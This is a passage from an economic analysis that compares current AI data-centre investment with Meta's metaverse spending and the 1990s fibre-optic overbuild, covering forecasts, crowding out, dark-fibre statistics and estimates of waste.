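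Meta decided in late 2025 that it would need outside capital. *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that managers gave the board forecasts in May 2026 showing that the company would need hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, starting as early as that autumn. Meta has stopped buying back shares, on which it spent $26.3 billion in 2025, and has turned to debt.

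Selling new Class A shares would have weakened Zuckerberg's control. He told a committee of directors that he would not support a large sale that reduced his voting power, although Gerut reports that Meta could have raised about $700 billion before he lost his majority. He and the committee negotiated for eight months, during which the directors discussed resigning. They settled on a new non-voting Class C share. Every shareholder is due to receive one for each share they own after 19 January 2027, and Meta expects to sell more of them to raise money.

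Some Class A shareholders have sued in Delaware to block the plan, alleging that Zuckerberg "bullied" the committee (Dina, 2026, *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan*). The court has not yet ruled on the claim.

The plan also weakens the argument that Zuckerberg's own stake will keep him careful. He could sell a fifth of his new shares at once for about $23.8 billion. That would reduce his stake from 13.4% to about 12% and leave his votes unchanged.

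Even so, Meta's need for outside money gives investors a power over AI spending that they never had over the metaverse. They can't vote a project down, but they can refuse to buy the new shares or insist on a lower price. Jensen thought managers with spare cash could avoid this kind of scrutiny. How much it restrains Meta will depend on how badly the company needs the money, and its advertising business alone could still pay for a smaller programme.

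### Why the comparison is weaker for Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet

Alphabet's founders also control their company through shares with ten votes each, and the company has had non-voting shares since 2014. The larger difference from Meta is that Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft rent computing power to other companies.

Outside customers have to decide that rented computing is worth paying for, which gives investors evidence they lack when Meta uses its own data centres. Anmuth's April note relied on such evidence. Google Cloud's backlog, the work customers had ordered but not yet received, had nearly doubled in three months, and Amazon's had grown by half. Renting also limits the damage from a bad product, because Alphabet could rent its chips to another company if Google's own AI assistant failed.

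Investors seemed to recognise this in October 2025, when Alphabet and Amazon shares rose after their results and Microsoft's fell less than Meta's. Orders don't rule out waste, because customers can misjudge their needs or run out of money. But critics of these three companies have to explain why the customers are wrong, because they can't blame a chief executive whom nobody can overrule.

Zuckerberg said in July 2026 that Meta would sell some of its AI technology to other businesses, but in October Moadel still described the company as having no outside renters to share the cost of its data centres. Selling access to its own models would bring in revenue, but it would protect Meta less than renting out the computers. Businesses will pay for Meta's models only if the models are good, so those sales would disappear in the very case Li warned about.

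## Whether a failed investment is a loss to society

Meta's shareholders paid for Reality Labs. In *Did Mark Zuckerberg Throw $77 Billion of Our Money into the Toilet?* (December 2025), the economist Dean Baker argued that the public had paid too, and that AI could cost the public far more.

### Baker's argument

Baker accepts that companies make bad investments all the time, and that the money belonged to Meta and its investors. The rest of the argument runs as follows:

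1. A country gets richer largely because its companies invest in things that raise productivity, as Ford did with cheap cars and Apple with home computers and smartphones.
2. Meta's project used software engineers, other staff, office space, computers and electricity.
3. These people and resources had better uses. The builders of Meta's offices, for example, might have built affordable housing in the San Francisco Bay Area.
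4. The failure was therefore "a cost to society" as well as a loss in Meta's accounts.
5. AI companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars, hiring many of the best software engineers and straining the electricity grid, so the same mistake would do much more damage.

Baker then asks whether Zuckerberg has become a better judge of investments since 2020, and suspects not. Zuckerberg's judgment affects how likely Meta's AI spending is to fail, but Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet made their own decisions. The five steps concern how much would be lost if the spending failed.

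### What the metaverse cost the public

Meta's $77 billion loss moved money from its shareholders to its staff, landlords and suppliers. Society lost whatever those people would have made for someone else, not the $77 billion itself.

Suppose Reality Labs paid an engineer $400,000 a year, and the engineer's best other offer was $300,000 from a company making hospital software. If the engineer's work there would have been worth $300,000 to hospitals, a wasted year at Reality Labs cost society $300,000. The other $100,000 was a transfer from shareholders to the engineer. But if the other offer came from a company trying to take advertisers from a rival, the work would mostly have shifted business between the two companies without creating much value, and the cost to society might be only $50,000. The cost can also exceed the salary, for instance if the engineer would have written free software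 that thousands of companies went on to use.

Pay is still a reasonable first guess at the social cost, because Meta had to outbid other employers who expected these engineers' work to be valuable. A cost in the tens of billions of dollars is therefore plausible, but Baker doesn't estimate it. Many of the engineers would probably have worked on other products at Meta or another large technology company, so the social cost depends mostly on how useful those products would have been. The three game studios that Meta bought and later closed are a clearer loss, because they were already making games before the purchase.

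Baker's third step also assumes that the people and equipment would otherwise have been busy. Society gives up very little when a company hires someone who would have been unemployed. US unemployment was low for most of the period, so the assumption is fair for everything after 2020. The housing example is weaker because planning rules restrict building in the Bay Area, and an office that Meta didn't build would not automatically have become flats.

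Knowledge that spreads to other companies reduces the loss. Engineers who leave Reality Labs take what they learned about displays and sensors with them, and a rival can study Meta's glasses without paying for the research. However, the same engineers would also have learned and shared things if they had worked elsewhere. The loss is smaller only if the knowledge that spread from Reality Labs was worth more than what would have spread from those other jobs, and it may have been worth less.

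A company can usually deduct a failing division's costs from its taxable profits. At the US federal rate of 21%, a $77 billion loss would reduce Meta's tax by about $16 billion. This shifts part of the loss from shareholders to taxpayers but doesn't add to the total cost to society.

### What AI is taking from other uses

*The AI Boom's Two Engines*, by the Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026), puts current spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of US GDP. That is about 40 times what Reality Labs cost to run in 2025. Meta could hire headset engineers with little effect on prices, but AI companies buy so much that they raise prices for everyone else.

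Economists usually use "crowding out" to mean that government borrowing pushes up interest rates and so discourages private investment. Paul Krugman (2026) argues in *AI Versus Everything Else* that AI spending now has the same effect. He points out that crowding out needs an economy near full employment, because otherwise the new spending can use idle workers.

Memory chip manufacturers have switched production to the fast, high-bandwidth memory that AI systems need, so they make less for phones and laptops. One Hong Kong shop told AFP that the price of 16GB of computer memory had risen from HK$300–400 to HK$1,500 (*AI keeps consumer prices high in ‘RAMaggedon’ chip crunch*, 2026). AI orders take about half of all memory capacity, according to forecasts from the research firm IDC cited in *Your Next Phone Could Cost 30% More* (Faisal, 2026). IDC expects phone shipments to fall by 14%, or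 about 177 million phones, in 2026 and by another 12.6% in 2027.

Much of the extra money spent on memory is a transfer from buyers to chipmakers, though. The research firm Counterpoint found that revenue from DRAM, the main type of working memory, rose 369% in a year to nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose only about 4% (TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*). At the old prices, the additional shipments would have added less than $2 billion. Revenue rose by more than $150 billion, partly because the newer memory costs more to make but largely because buyers were competing for a limited supply. The loss to society is the phones and computers that people would have bought, or bought sooner, at the old prices.

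Chip packaging joins an AI chip to its memory and connects both to a circuit board. Few companies can do the most advanced kind, but it is used mainly for AI chips, so a shortage mostly affects which AI company gets its chips first. A packaging shortage probably takes less from the rest of the economy than the memory shortage does.

**Electricity.** PJM runs the largest US electricity market, which serves 66 million people. It holds auctions that pay power plants to be available when demand is high. PJM's independent market monitor attributed nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions to data centres (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). These auctions cover only part of the cost of power. In a later report, the monitor attributed 9% of all wholesale costs to data centres. Those costs had risen 46% to $56.7 billion so far that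 year (Howland, 2026, *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs so far*).

Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) put more of the blame on PJM in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*. They rebuilt its planning model and estimate that errors in it will cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their employer, SemiAnalysis, sells energy research, but their objection is serious because a badly designed auction can turn a modest rise in demand into a very large rise in price. As with memory, part of the higher price goes to the owners of power plants that already existed.

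Displacement is easier to see with grid connections, because a grid operator often allocates them in order of application and a late applicant can't get one by paying more. Marciniak describes how some housing developers in West London heard from 2022 onwards that they might have to wait until 2037. Data centres along the M4 motorway had taken much of the local capacity, although population growth and electrification also contributed to the shortage. The first warnings came before the AI boom, so ordinary cloud computing must have caused much of the problem, but AI adds to the same queue.

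Spending on US commercial and industrial buildings other than data centres and power plants fell 13% in a year after adjusting for costs, according to Furman. Spending on factories fell 22%, and spending on offices and warehouses fell 13% each. AI can't explain all of the decline, because remote work has hurt demand for offices, and a wave of subsidised chip and battery plants had made factory building unusually high.

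In *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) responds to an essay in which Krugman said that AI did nothing for most Americans. Smith shows that construction jobs have increased since late 2022 and that construction workers' real wages have risen since the middle of that year. This is good for builders, but rising wages also suggest that builders are scarce, in which case a data centre probably takes some of them from other projects. Smith notes that deportations have also made builders scarcer, so AI is only one cause of the scarcity.

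Baker's claim about engineers is hard to test because nobody can observe the research they would otherwise have done. Marciniak cites a study by Ahmed and Wahed of 171,394 computer-science papers, which found that large technology companies and elite universities increased their presence at conferences as deep learning spread, while that of other universities declined. Unequal access to computing power was an important reason. This shows that research moved to richer institutions, but not whether it became less useful.

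*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects that capital spending by Oracle and the four largest hyperscalers will exceed their combined operating cash flow in 2026 for the first time. The companies therefore compete with other borrowers for loans. Brainard (2025), a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, argued that AI's demand for capital raises financing costs and squeezes other industries, especially capital-intensive ones.

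Krugman explains why higher interest rates hurt other borrowers more than AI companies. A chip that lasts five years loses 20% of its value each year, so with interest at 5% it costs its owner 25% of its price a year. A building that lasts fifty years loses 2%, so it costs 7%. If interest rises to 7%, the chip's yearly cost rises by 8% and the building's by 29%. AI companies therefore keep buying chips when higher rates make housebuilders stop building.

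The overall figures fit the view that AI spending has displaced other investment. Furman finds that private investment outside data centres, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Had it kept its share, it would be about $220 billion a year higher. Some of the fall has other causes, and government deficits also push up interest rates, so the amount AI displaced is uncertain, though it is very unlikely to be zero.

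Krugman finds that other investment rose during the technology boom of the 1990s because large inflows of foreign money helped to pay for it, and he sees no such inflow now. If he is right, each dollar wasted on AI would cost Americans more in lost investment elsewhere than a dollar wasted on fibre did.

Krugman also argues that the US tax code subsidises data centres. A subsidy lets a company go ahead with a project that isn't worth its full cost, so companies' willingness to pay for these resources is weaker evidence that AI is the best use of them.

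### Why a boost to GDP does not settle the matter

In the best recent estimate, Furman used the Federal Reserve's economic model and found that building data centres had raised US GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. That is a small effect, although defenders of AI spending often argue that it has kept the economy growing.

Spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. Furman assumes that 75% of this went on imports, including close to 90% of the spending on computers. Subtracting the imports leaves about 0.3% of GDP. The rise in share prices that came with AI also made shareholders richer and encouraged them to spend, which brings the total effect to about 0.6% of GDP.

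Even a much larger figure would not show that the resources were well used. If a company pays American builders $100 million for a data centre, GDP rises by about $100 million whether or not the centre ever has a customer. Research counts as investment too, so Reality Labs also added to GDP while it was losing money.

GDP figures also don't show what would have happened without the investment. Fortune (2025) reported an earlier calculation by Furman that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025. Furman added that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and growth in other industries might have made up about half of the lost growth.

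The small effect on GDP doesn't show that AI spending is wasteful, because a chip made in Taiwan can be as useful as one made in Arizona. But Americans still have to pay for the imported chip. Furman notes that the overall trade balance has hardly changed, because the rest of the trade deficit shrank as imports for AI surged. In effect, the country has been importing less of other goods or exporting more, although tariffs may explain part of that.

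Whether the spending was worthwhile depends on what the data centres produce once they are running. Carpinelli and colleagues calculated in January 2026 that, at the rates of use and prices of the time, services from new data centres could soon add about as much to GDP as building them had. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues judge that AI has so far had only a small effect on productivity, while its demand for memory and other inputs, together with higher software prices, has raised inflation. One would expect this early in either a successful or a failing programme, because the costs come first in both.

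### Capital in search of an outlet

In *Remember the Metaverse?* (Talking Points Memo, October 2026), the journalist Josh Marshall gives a reason to distrust AI spending that has little to do with AI itself. He argues that for thirty years there has been too much capital for too few productive investments, which has produced one bubble after another. By the mid-2010s, the big technology companies were growing more slowly and badly wanted something to restore their earlier growth. They tried cryptocurrency and then the metaverse, before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

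Marshall compares figures from two consultancies. McKinsey predicted in June 2022 that the metaverse could be worth $5 trillion by 2030, and Bain says AI must reach $6 trillion by 2031 to keep up with the investment in it. McKinsey was estimating how large the metaverse could become, while Bain was calculating how large AI must become to justify its cost. McKinsey's error is a good reason to distrust forecasts of new markets, but it applies less to Bain's figure, which isn't a forecast.

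Marshall accepts that AI is "a real thing in a way the Metaverse never was", with value in at least some parts of the economy, and doubts only that it can live up to its promoters' predictions. The history explains why companies were ready to spend so much so quickly. We can infer little from their eagerness about how the investment will turn out, since an eager investor can still be right. But the history does suggest that the size of the spending is poor evidence of how good the opportunity is, because these companies had also spent heavily on worse ones.

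Marshall's view is also hard to reconcile with Baker's. If there were too few productive investments available, the money Meta put into the metaverse had no very good alternative use, and society lost little. That is easiest to believe of 2020 and 2021, when interest rates were close to zero. By late 2026 interest rates were high and companies were competing for loans, memory and electricity. Capital now has other uses, so wasting it is a greater loss to society than it was when Meta started on the metaverse.

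### Failures as the price of finding successes

The best reply to Baker is that good bets often fail, so an economy has to pay for failures to get any successes. Suppose companies try twenty new technologies at $10 billion each. Eighteen fail completely and two are worth $150 billion each. The companies have spent $200 billion to get $300 billion, an excellent result, but a critic could still point to eighteen failures and $180 billion of waste. A single failure like the metaverse is compatible with a system that allocates capital very well.

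Baker's own examples support the reply. Henry Ford's first car company closed in less than two years, and Apple had expensive failures before the iPhone. Experts who try to pick winners in advance often do badly too. Smith quotes Krugman's 1998 prediction that by about 2005 the internet would turn out to have mattered no more to the economy than the fax machine.

Krugman complains, with some justice, that people treat a failed public project as proof that governments can't invest, but shrug at a private failure like Meta's $80 billion metaverse loss. A consistent standard would draw little from a single failure in either case.

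The reply works less well for spending that continues after the evidence has turned bad, as Meta's spending on Reality Labs did, and less well for AI than for the metaverse. In the example of the twenty technologies, the failures are tolerable because each is small and they don't all happen together. The hyperscalers are all betting on demand for the same thing, and Van Nieuwerburgh expects the US programme to average 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the country's railways or electrification took. A smaller programme could give them much of the same information about that demand. People with no stake in the result already face higher phone prices and longer waits for grid connections. Marciniak therefore wants companies to build in stages where they can, and to bear more of the costs their projects impose on others.

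## How the fibre-optic overbuild happened

The fibre builders were all betting on one source of demand, internet traffic, just as today's hyperscalers are all betting on AI. Most believed traffic was growing about twelvefold a year, when it was only doubling. While they laid cable for traffic that never came, engineers found ways to send far more data through each fibre.

### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

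In April 1998 Margherio, Henry and colleagues wrote in *The Emerging Digital Economy*, a report for the US Commerce Department, that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. They made the claim twice and on one page credited it to UUNET, a subsidiary of the carrier WorldCom that ran one of the largest internet backbones (the long-distance links between cities). The Associated Press reported that "the government said" it, which made a company's estimate sound like an official statistic.

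The department relied on two outside sources and measured nothing itself. For the UUNET estimate, it cited a paper by the software company Inktomi that quoted UUNET's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell, as the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko explains in *off-topic*, a message to a network engineers' mailing list (Odlyzko, 2010). Its other source was a phone interview with someone at the market research firm J.D. Power, according to TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003). Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* traces the claim to a WorldCom press release of February 1997.

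Odlyzko and Kerry Coffman, then colleagues at AT&T's research laboratories, looked for evidence and found in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998) that traffic was growing about 100% a year. They found much the same rate in *Growth of the Internet* (2001). Their starting point is reliable, because a government agency funded the main US backbone until the end of 1994 and measured its traffic precisely. Private companies then took over and mostly kept their figures secret. Coffman and Odlyzko give ranges for the later totals because they had to piece them together from networks that did publish data.

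| December | Traffic on US backbones (terabytes a month) | Traffic if it had doubled every 100 days from December 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 16.3 | |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 236,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |

The gap grows quickly because the error compounds. Three years contain 10.95 periods of 100 days, so traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 1,980-fold (2^10.95) in that time, while traffic that doubles every year grows 8-fold. A company that used the faster rate in 1997 to plan a network for 2000 would have expected about 250 times as much traffic as arrived.

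The claim that internet traffic doubled every three months had once been nearly true. Between December 1994 and December 1996, traffic grew 92-fold, doubling every 112 days, as web browsers brought the public online. In 1997, traffic went back to doubling every year, as it had in the early 1990s. UUNET's chief operating officer still told the Washington Post in September 2000 that usage had doubled every three months for five years, according to Dreazen's 2002 Wall Street Journal article, *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*.

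Simple arithmetic would have shown that internet traffic was not doubling every three months. Coffman and Odlyzko calculated that if it had done so from the end of 1994, each of America's 150 million internet users would have been receiving about 5 million bits a second, day and night, by the end of 2000. Most home users had modems that could receive at most 28,000 bits a second.

### Why the claim survived

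UUNET seems to have been describing its own network rather than the internet's traffic. WorldCom officials later told Dreazen that the figure referred to the capacity of the company's backbone, and people familiar with the matter said UUNET routinely counted capacity as traffic. Capacity can grow much faster than traffic when a company builds ahead of demand. According to Odlyzko's message, O'Dell wrote in an email at the end of 2000 that traffic was doubling each year and capacity was growing eightfold. Investors who took the figure for traffic were therefore treating one company's construction as evidence of customer demand.

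Odlyzko asked veterans of the period for their memories and summarised the replies in a second message. By the late 1990s, many engineers at the large networks could see that the claim was false but did not say so publicly. Some didn't want to embarrass a colleague in a small profession. Others found the claim useful because nobody examined their expansion plans closely while the internet seemed to be growing so fast. Managers at Genuity, a smaller backbone company, feared that denying the claim would make it look as though Genuity was losing customers. Those who believed it mostly worked at small providers whose own traffic really had grown enormously, in one case 1,000-fold in two years.

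At the end of 2000, AT&T's internet division was telling customers that traffic grew tenfold a year. Coffman and Odlyzko had already worked out the correct growth rate within AT&T, but the division's managers had not heard of their work. Odlyzko convinced them at a meeting that the tenfold figure was wrong, but many of those present seemed disappointed. The false figure had made AT&T appear to be losing market share, which had helped the division get money from the rest of the company.

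The fibre builders do poorly on Section 1's test of a bad decision, which is what people could have known at the time. Coffman and Odlyzko published their first measurements in 1998, early in the boom. According to Odlyzko's *Internet growth*, James Crowe, the head of Level 3, was still citing the faster rate to financial analysts two years later as proof that the supply of fibre could not meet demand.

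Builders also made a second mistake, which was to apply the internet's supposed growth rate to everything their networks carried. In *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, a set of slides from 2002, Odlyzko breaks down the bandwidth of US long-distance networks at the end of 1997:

| Use | Share of bandwidth | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Voice calls | 45% | 10% |
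| Companies' private data lines | 45% | 40% |
| Internet | 10% | 100% |

At those rates, total demand over the next four years would grow by

0.45 × 1.1^4 + 0.45 × 1.4^4 + 0.10 × 2^4 ≈ 4.0

which agrees with Odlyzko's estimate that it roughly quadrupled. If internet traffic had doubled every 100 days instead, it would have grown about 25,000-fold and total demand about 2,500-fold.

The belief that capacity creates its own demand made the forecasts seem safer. Jack Grubman, the best-known telecom analyst of the time, wrote in 1998 that bandwidth would fill up "like the attic of a house". Coffman and Odlyzko checked this against traffic on Britain's academic network, which doubled the capacity of its link to the United States in May 1998. A press release suggested that users had filled the new capacity almost at once. But daily records show that traffic rose by less than a third, and weekday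 use of the link fell from nearly 60% of capacity to about 35%. When Switzerland's academic network tripled the capacity of its transatlantic link later that year, traffic spurted only briefly.

A company could forecast traffic correctly and still suffer from its rivals' errors. Global Crossing planned its transatlantic cable on the assumption that traffic would double each year, according to a message from Odlyzko in the mailing-list discussion *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*. It also assumed that rivals would struggle to get undersea fibre, cable-laying ships and permits. Rivals who expected faster growth managed to build anyway, and Global Crossing went bankrupt.

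Coffman and Odlyzko found that traffic growth was remarkably stable from 1997 to 2000, before the crash, and they blame the crash on investors realising that the growth they expected had never existed. So rapid growth in the use of AI does not by itself rule out an overbuild. That growth has to be compared with the forecasts behind the construction.

### How each strand came to carry more

A laser at one end of an optical fibre sends data as flashes of light, and a detector at the other end reads them. Wavelength-division multiplexing (WDM) sends light from many lasers through one strand, each laser producing a slightly different colour. One device combines the beams at the start of the line, and another separates them at the end. Amplifiers along the route strengthen all the colours together, so a company can usually add a colour by installing equipment at the two ends, without digging.

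Telecom companies had first underestimated how much capacity they would need. Around 1990, carriers and equipment makers argued that WDM would be unnecessary, according to Coffman and Odlyzko, and around 1995 most thought eight colours would be enough for the foreseeable future. By 2001 carriers could buy equipment with 80 colours. The data rate of each colour had also risen, from a typical 2.5 billion bits a second (2.5 Gbit/s) to 10 Gbit/s.

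The table shows how this affected a cable with 100 strands. Data going in opposite directions usually travel on separate strands, so the cable has 50 working pairs.

| | About 1996 | About 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Colours per strand | 8 | 80 |
| Speed of each colour | 2.5 Gbit/s | 10 Gbit/s |
| Capacity of one strand | 20 Gbit/s | 800 Gbit/s |
| Capacity of the cable in each direction | 1,000 Gbit/s | 40,000 Gbit/s |
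| Capacity if the company lays four more such cables | | 200,000 Gbit/s |

Odlyzko estimated that total traffic on US internet backbones averaged about 300 Gbit/s at the end of 2002. One pair of fibre strands with the best equipment could have carried it all if it had been travelling between the same two places.

Odlyzko estimates that the length of long-distance fibre nationwide grew fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, while WDM raised the capacity of each strand about 100-fold. (The increase per strand is larger than the 40-fold rise in the table, probably because many strands in use in 1997 had older equipment with fewer colours.) Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew fourfold.

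Without WDM, five times as much fibre would have met four times the demand with a little to spare. WDM alone would have given the builders far more capacity than they needed, even with no new cable. The false forecast explains why they kept laying cable anyway. Someone who expected demand to grow 2,500-fold would have thought even a 500-fold increase in capacity too small.

Some shortages don't show up in national totals. A company might own plenty of fibre between New York and Chicago but none on a route where its customers needed it. Some older fibre also needed expensive correction before it could carry 10 Gbit/s signals (Hardy, 2002, *Is too much fiber not enough?*), so carriers sometimes found it cheaper to use new strands and leave old ones idle.

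Sharp (2026), in the investment newsletter *The Ghosts of Bubbles Past*, expects that a similar jump in efficiency could ruin companies that build AI data centres. The comparison is reasonable in one respect, since better software can get more work out of chips already installed, just as WDM got more out of fibre already in the ground. But WDM led to a glut because capacity rose so much faster than demand, and Sharp doesn't estimate how much more AI people would use if it became cheaper.

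### Why companies laid so many spare strands

Most of the cost of a fibre route comes from digging the trench and buying the right to cross the land. The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002) puts the cost of building in the city at $1 million a mile or more. The glass is cheap by comparison, so companies laid cables with as many as 432 strands. Odlyzko adds that carriers often buried four pipes and pulled cable through only one, so they could add more later without digging again.

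Suppose a trench costs $1 million a mile and each strand costs $100 a mile. A company that needs 20 strands can add 400 spare ones for $40,000 a mile. Ignoring interest, the spare strands are worth buying if the company would otherwise have more than a 4% chance of needing a second trench. If it never uses them, 95% of its fibre stays dark, but the dark strands account for less than 4% of what it spent.

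Unused colours cost even less. A company needs some shared equipment to light a strand, but it can then buy transmitters one colour at a time as customers arrive. A strand that carries eight of a possible 80 colours leaves 90% of its potential capacity idle, but the company has not paid for the other 72 transmitters.

New networks are also meant to be fairly empty. Richard Mack of KMI, a market research company, told Hardy that carriers might plan for a cable to last 10 or 15 years before they laid another. According to OFS Fitel, a fibre manufacturer, networks had historically operated with 30% to 60% of their strands lit.

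The low price of strands is a good reason to lay thick cables, but not to build unnecessary routes. A company that digs a trench where nobody needs one wastes the $1 million however many strands it lays. The equipment makers' trade association, the Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA), concluded that carriers had mostly built between the same large cities, according to Lightwave's *TIA calls for more U.S. optical capacity*. The number of redundant trenches would be a better measure of the waste than the number of dark strands, but it is much harder to find.

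### Where the dark-fibre figures come from

Articles comparing AI with fibre tend to quote one of two statistics. Fierce Network's *Will data centers follow fiber as the new tech ‘glut’?* reports that companies were using only 2.7% of the recently laid fibre by 2002. The other statistic, from Smith, is that 85% to 95% of the fibre was still unused four years after the crash.

Dreazen's article credits the 2.7% figure to the research firm TeleGeography and describes it as the share of installed fibre in use. It is probably the share of potential capacity in use. At around the same time, according to Laser Focus World, TeleGeography estimated that 10% of fibres carried traffic and that only 10% of the channels in those fibres were lit, which works out to 1% of potential capacity. TeleGeography's figures for potential capacity into Chicago and across Europe were similar, at 1.3% and 1.8% lit.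 The 2.7% is much closer to these figures than to the 10% of fibres carrying traffic, so its total very likely includes channels for which nobody had bought a transmitter.

Smith gives no source for the range of 85% to 95%. The 95% figure was already in a June 2001 Deseret News headline, *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*, and The Seattle Times called it an estimate in January 2002. Hardy suggests that people believed it partly because they confused it with a different statistic. A Merrill Lynch study of March 2001 had found that carriers used an average of 3% of their active capacity. That was close to the guess that only 5% of fibre was lit, but the same study put the lit share at 35%.

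| Figure | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | Merrill Lynch, 2001, in Hardy | Strands lit by US carriers |
| 25% | Research cited by the TIA, 2002, in Lightwave | Strands lit in US backbones |
| 22% | TeleChoice, 2001 | Strands lit on 22 routes between large US cities |
| 10% | TeleGeography, in Laser Focus World | Strands carrying traffic |
| 5–6% | Cook Report, 2002 | Long-distance strands lit, or likely to be |
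| 3% | Merrill Lynch, 2001, in Hardy | Average use of capacity that was already lit |
| 2.7% | TeleGeography, 2002, in Dreazen | Probably the lit share of potential capacity |

The TeleChoice figure comes from Channel Futures' *Yes, Virginia, There is a Glut* (2001). An average route had 690 strands, of which carriers had lit about 150. The lower estimate comes from Cook Report's *Trapped in a glut of surplus bandwidth with no apparent way out* (2002). Across all the estimates that count strands, the dark share of long-distance fibre ranges from 65% to 95%.

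Smith's total of over 80 million miles of fibre also makes the surplus look larger than it was. KMI counted about 106 million miles of fibre in the United States at the end of 2001, but only 23% of it was in long-distance networks. The rest was mostly local, and TeleGeography found a smaller surplus within cities than between them, according to Light Reading's *Metro fiber glut smaller than oversupply in long-haul transport* (2002). An estimate of the unused share of long-distance fibre therefore does not apply to all 80 million miles.

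Some people in the industry denied that there was a glut. TeleChoice, a consulting firm, reported in 2001 that 63% of the routes it studied were "at or near capacity", according to eWeek's *Study*. The firm counted only lit fibre, and its top telecom client was Williams Communications, a carrier with an interest in the answer, as *Is Fiber Glut Real?* notes.

OFS Fitel went further in 2002 and predicted a shortage by that winter. By then Merrill Lynch estimated average use of lit capacity at 10.7%, partly because it had changed its method to include backup capacity. OFS Fitel assumed traffic at busy times was ten times the average, which would require 107% of the available capacity. Merrill Lynch thought peaks were only five or six times the average, so carriers would need 54% to 64%. The president of the TIA, which agreed with OFS Fitel, warned that some callers would not get a dial tone.

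The shortage never came. Communications of the ACM's *Dark Fiber Is Lighting Up* describes a bust that lasted most of the following decade, when companies laid comparatively little fibre. The manufacturers were right that a low share of lit fibre is weak evidence of a surplus, but wrong to conclude that none existed.

### How much money went to waste

Estimates of the cost range from about $100 billion to $2 trillion, largely because they measure different things. The lowest, from IEEE ComSoc, covers everything companies spent on fibre networks, whether or not the networks proved useful.

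Odlyzko estimated spending on unnecessary networks at $150 billion in America and $50 billion elsewhere, according to an Economist article quoted by TaoSecurity. The American figure was about 1.5% of US GDP in 2000.

Larger figures mostly describe investors' losses. *Dark fiber* (2017) cites an estimate by Om Malik, who wrote a book about the crash, that $750 billion vanished. The Economist found that many estimates of the money lost in telecoms were around $1 trillion. A fall in share prices can be many times larger than the amount companies spent on cable, because investors had also paid for the profits they expected the cable to earn, and losing those expected profits doesn't waste labour or materials.

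The highest estimate of fibre spending is very unlikely to be right. ISE Magazine's *The Perils of Irrational Exuberance* suggests that companies spent perhaps as much as $2 trillion on 80–90 million miles of fibre networks from 1995 to 2000. But US telecom capital spending peaked at $121 billion in 2000, according to figures from Doms (2004) that Marciniak cites. Even if companies had spent that much in each of the six years, the total would have been $726 billion, including spending on mobile networks and local telephone lines.

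Doms's figures also allow a rough check on Odlyzko's. If capex rose in equal steps from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, the companies spent about $220 billion more in those years than they would have at the 1995 rate. Some of the increase went on mobile phones and other useful things, so Odlyzko's figure of $150 billion for unnecessary building looks possible but rather high. It is still the best of these figures to compare with AI spending, because it is the only one that estimates waste rather than total spending or losses on shares.

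### The fall in prices and investment

Bandwidth prices had fallen by an average of 65% in each of the two years before Dreazen's article, to about 12% of their earlier level. According to Deseret News, a ten-year lease on a line that could carry nearly 600 phone conversations cost IDT, an international phone company, $12 million in 1999 and $1.8 million two years later.

Prices could fall this far because carrying more data on a finished network costs a carrier very little. A carrier with debts would rather sell capacity cheaply than leave it idle. Stephan Beckert of TeleGeography said in 2002 that short-term costs and "the fear of bankruptcy court" were setting prices, according to InternetNews' *Bandwidth Price Plunge Nearing End?*. He warned that carriers could not stay solvent once prices fell below their costs.

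Traffic growth could not make up for the falling price. If traffic doubles in a year and the price falls by 65%, revenue falls by 30%, because 2 × 0.35 = 0.7. After two such years, the seller has lost about half its revenue. Traffic would have had to grow about 2.9-fold a year to keep revenue level.

By late 2002, buying enough capacity for all US backbone traffic cost only about $2 billion a year, according to Odlyzko's figures. Long-distance networks earned far more from phone calls and private lines than from the internet. But the builders had justified much of their new cable by the growth of the internet, and $2 billion a year was a tiny return on the $150 billion Odlyzko thought they had wasted.

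Telecom investment fell almost as quickly as prices. By Doms's figures, capex fell 60% in the two years after its peak, nearly back to its 1995 level. This accounted for much of the decline in total US IT investment after 2000. Equipment suppliers suffered too. Revenue at Ciena, which made WDM equipment, fell from $1.6 billion to $300 million, according to Smith.

The cuts probably went too far on some routes. A manager at OFS Fitel told Hardy that carriers were avoiding purchases they needed because investors would see buying any new equipment as irrational. OFS Fitel had an interest in saying this because it wanted to sell more fibre, but a carrier described similar pressure. The head of network planning at Broadwing, which had just finished a national network, said engineers now had to let equipment at the edge of the network run almost full before adding more.

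## Why competing firms can build too much capacity between them

False traffic figures explain much of the fibre overbuild, but companies can build too much between them even when each forecasts sensibly. Sometimes a company builds to win customers whom a rival could have served just as well. At other times nobody knows how large a market will become, and companies find out only after they have built too much.

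### Taking customers from a rival

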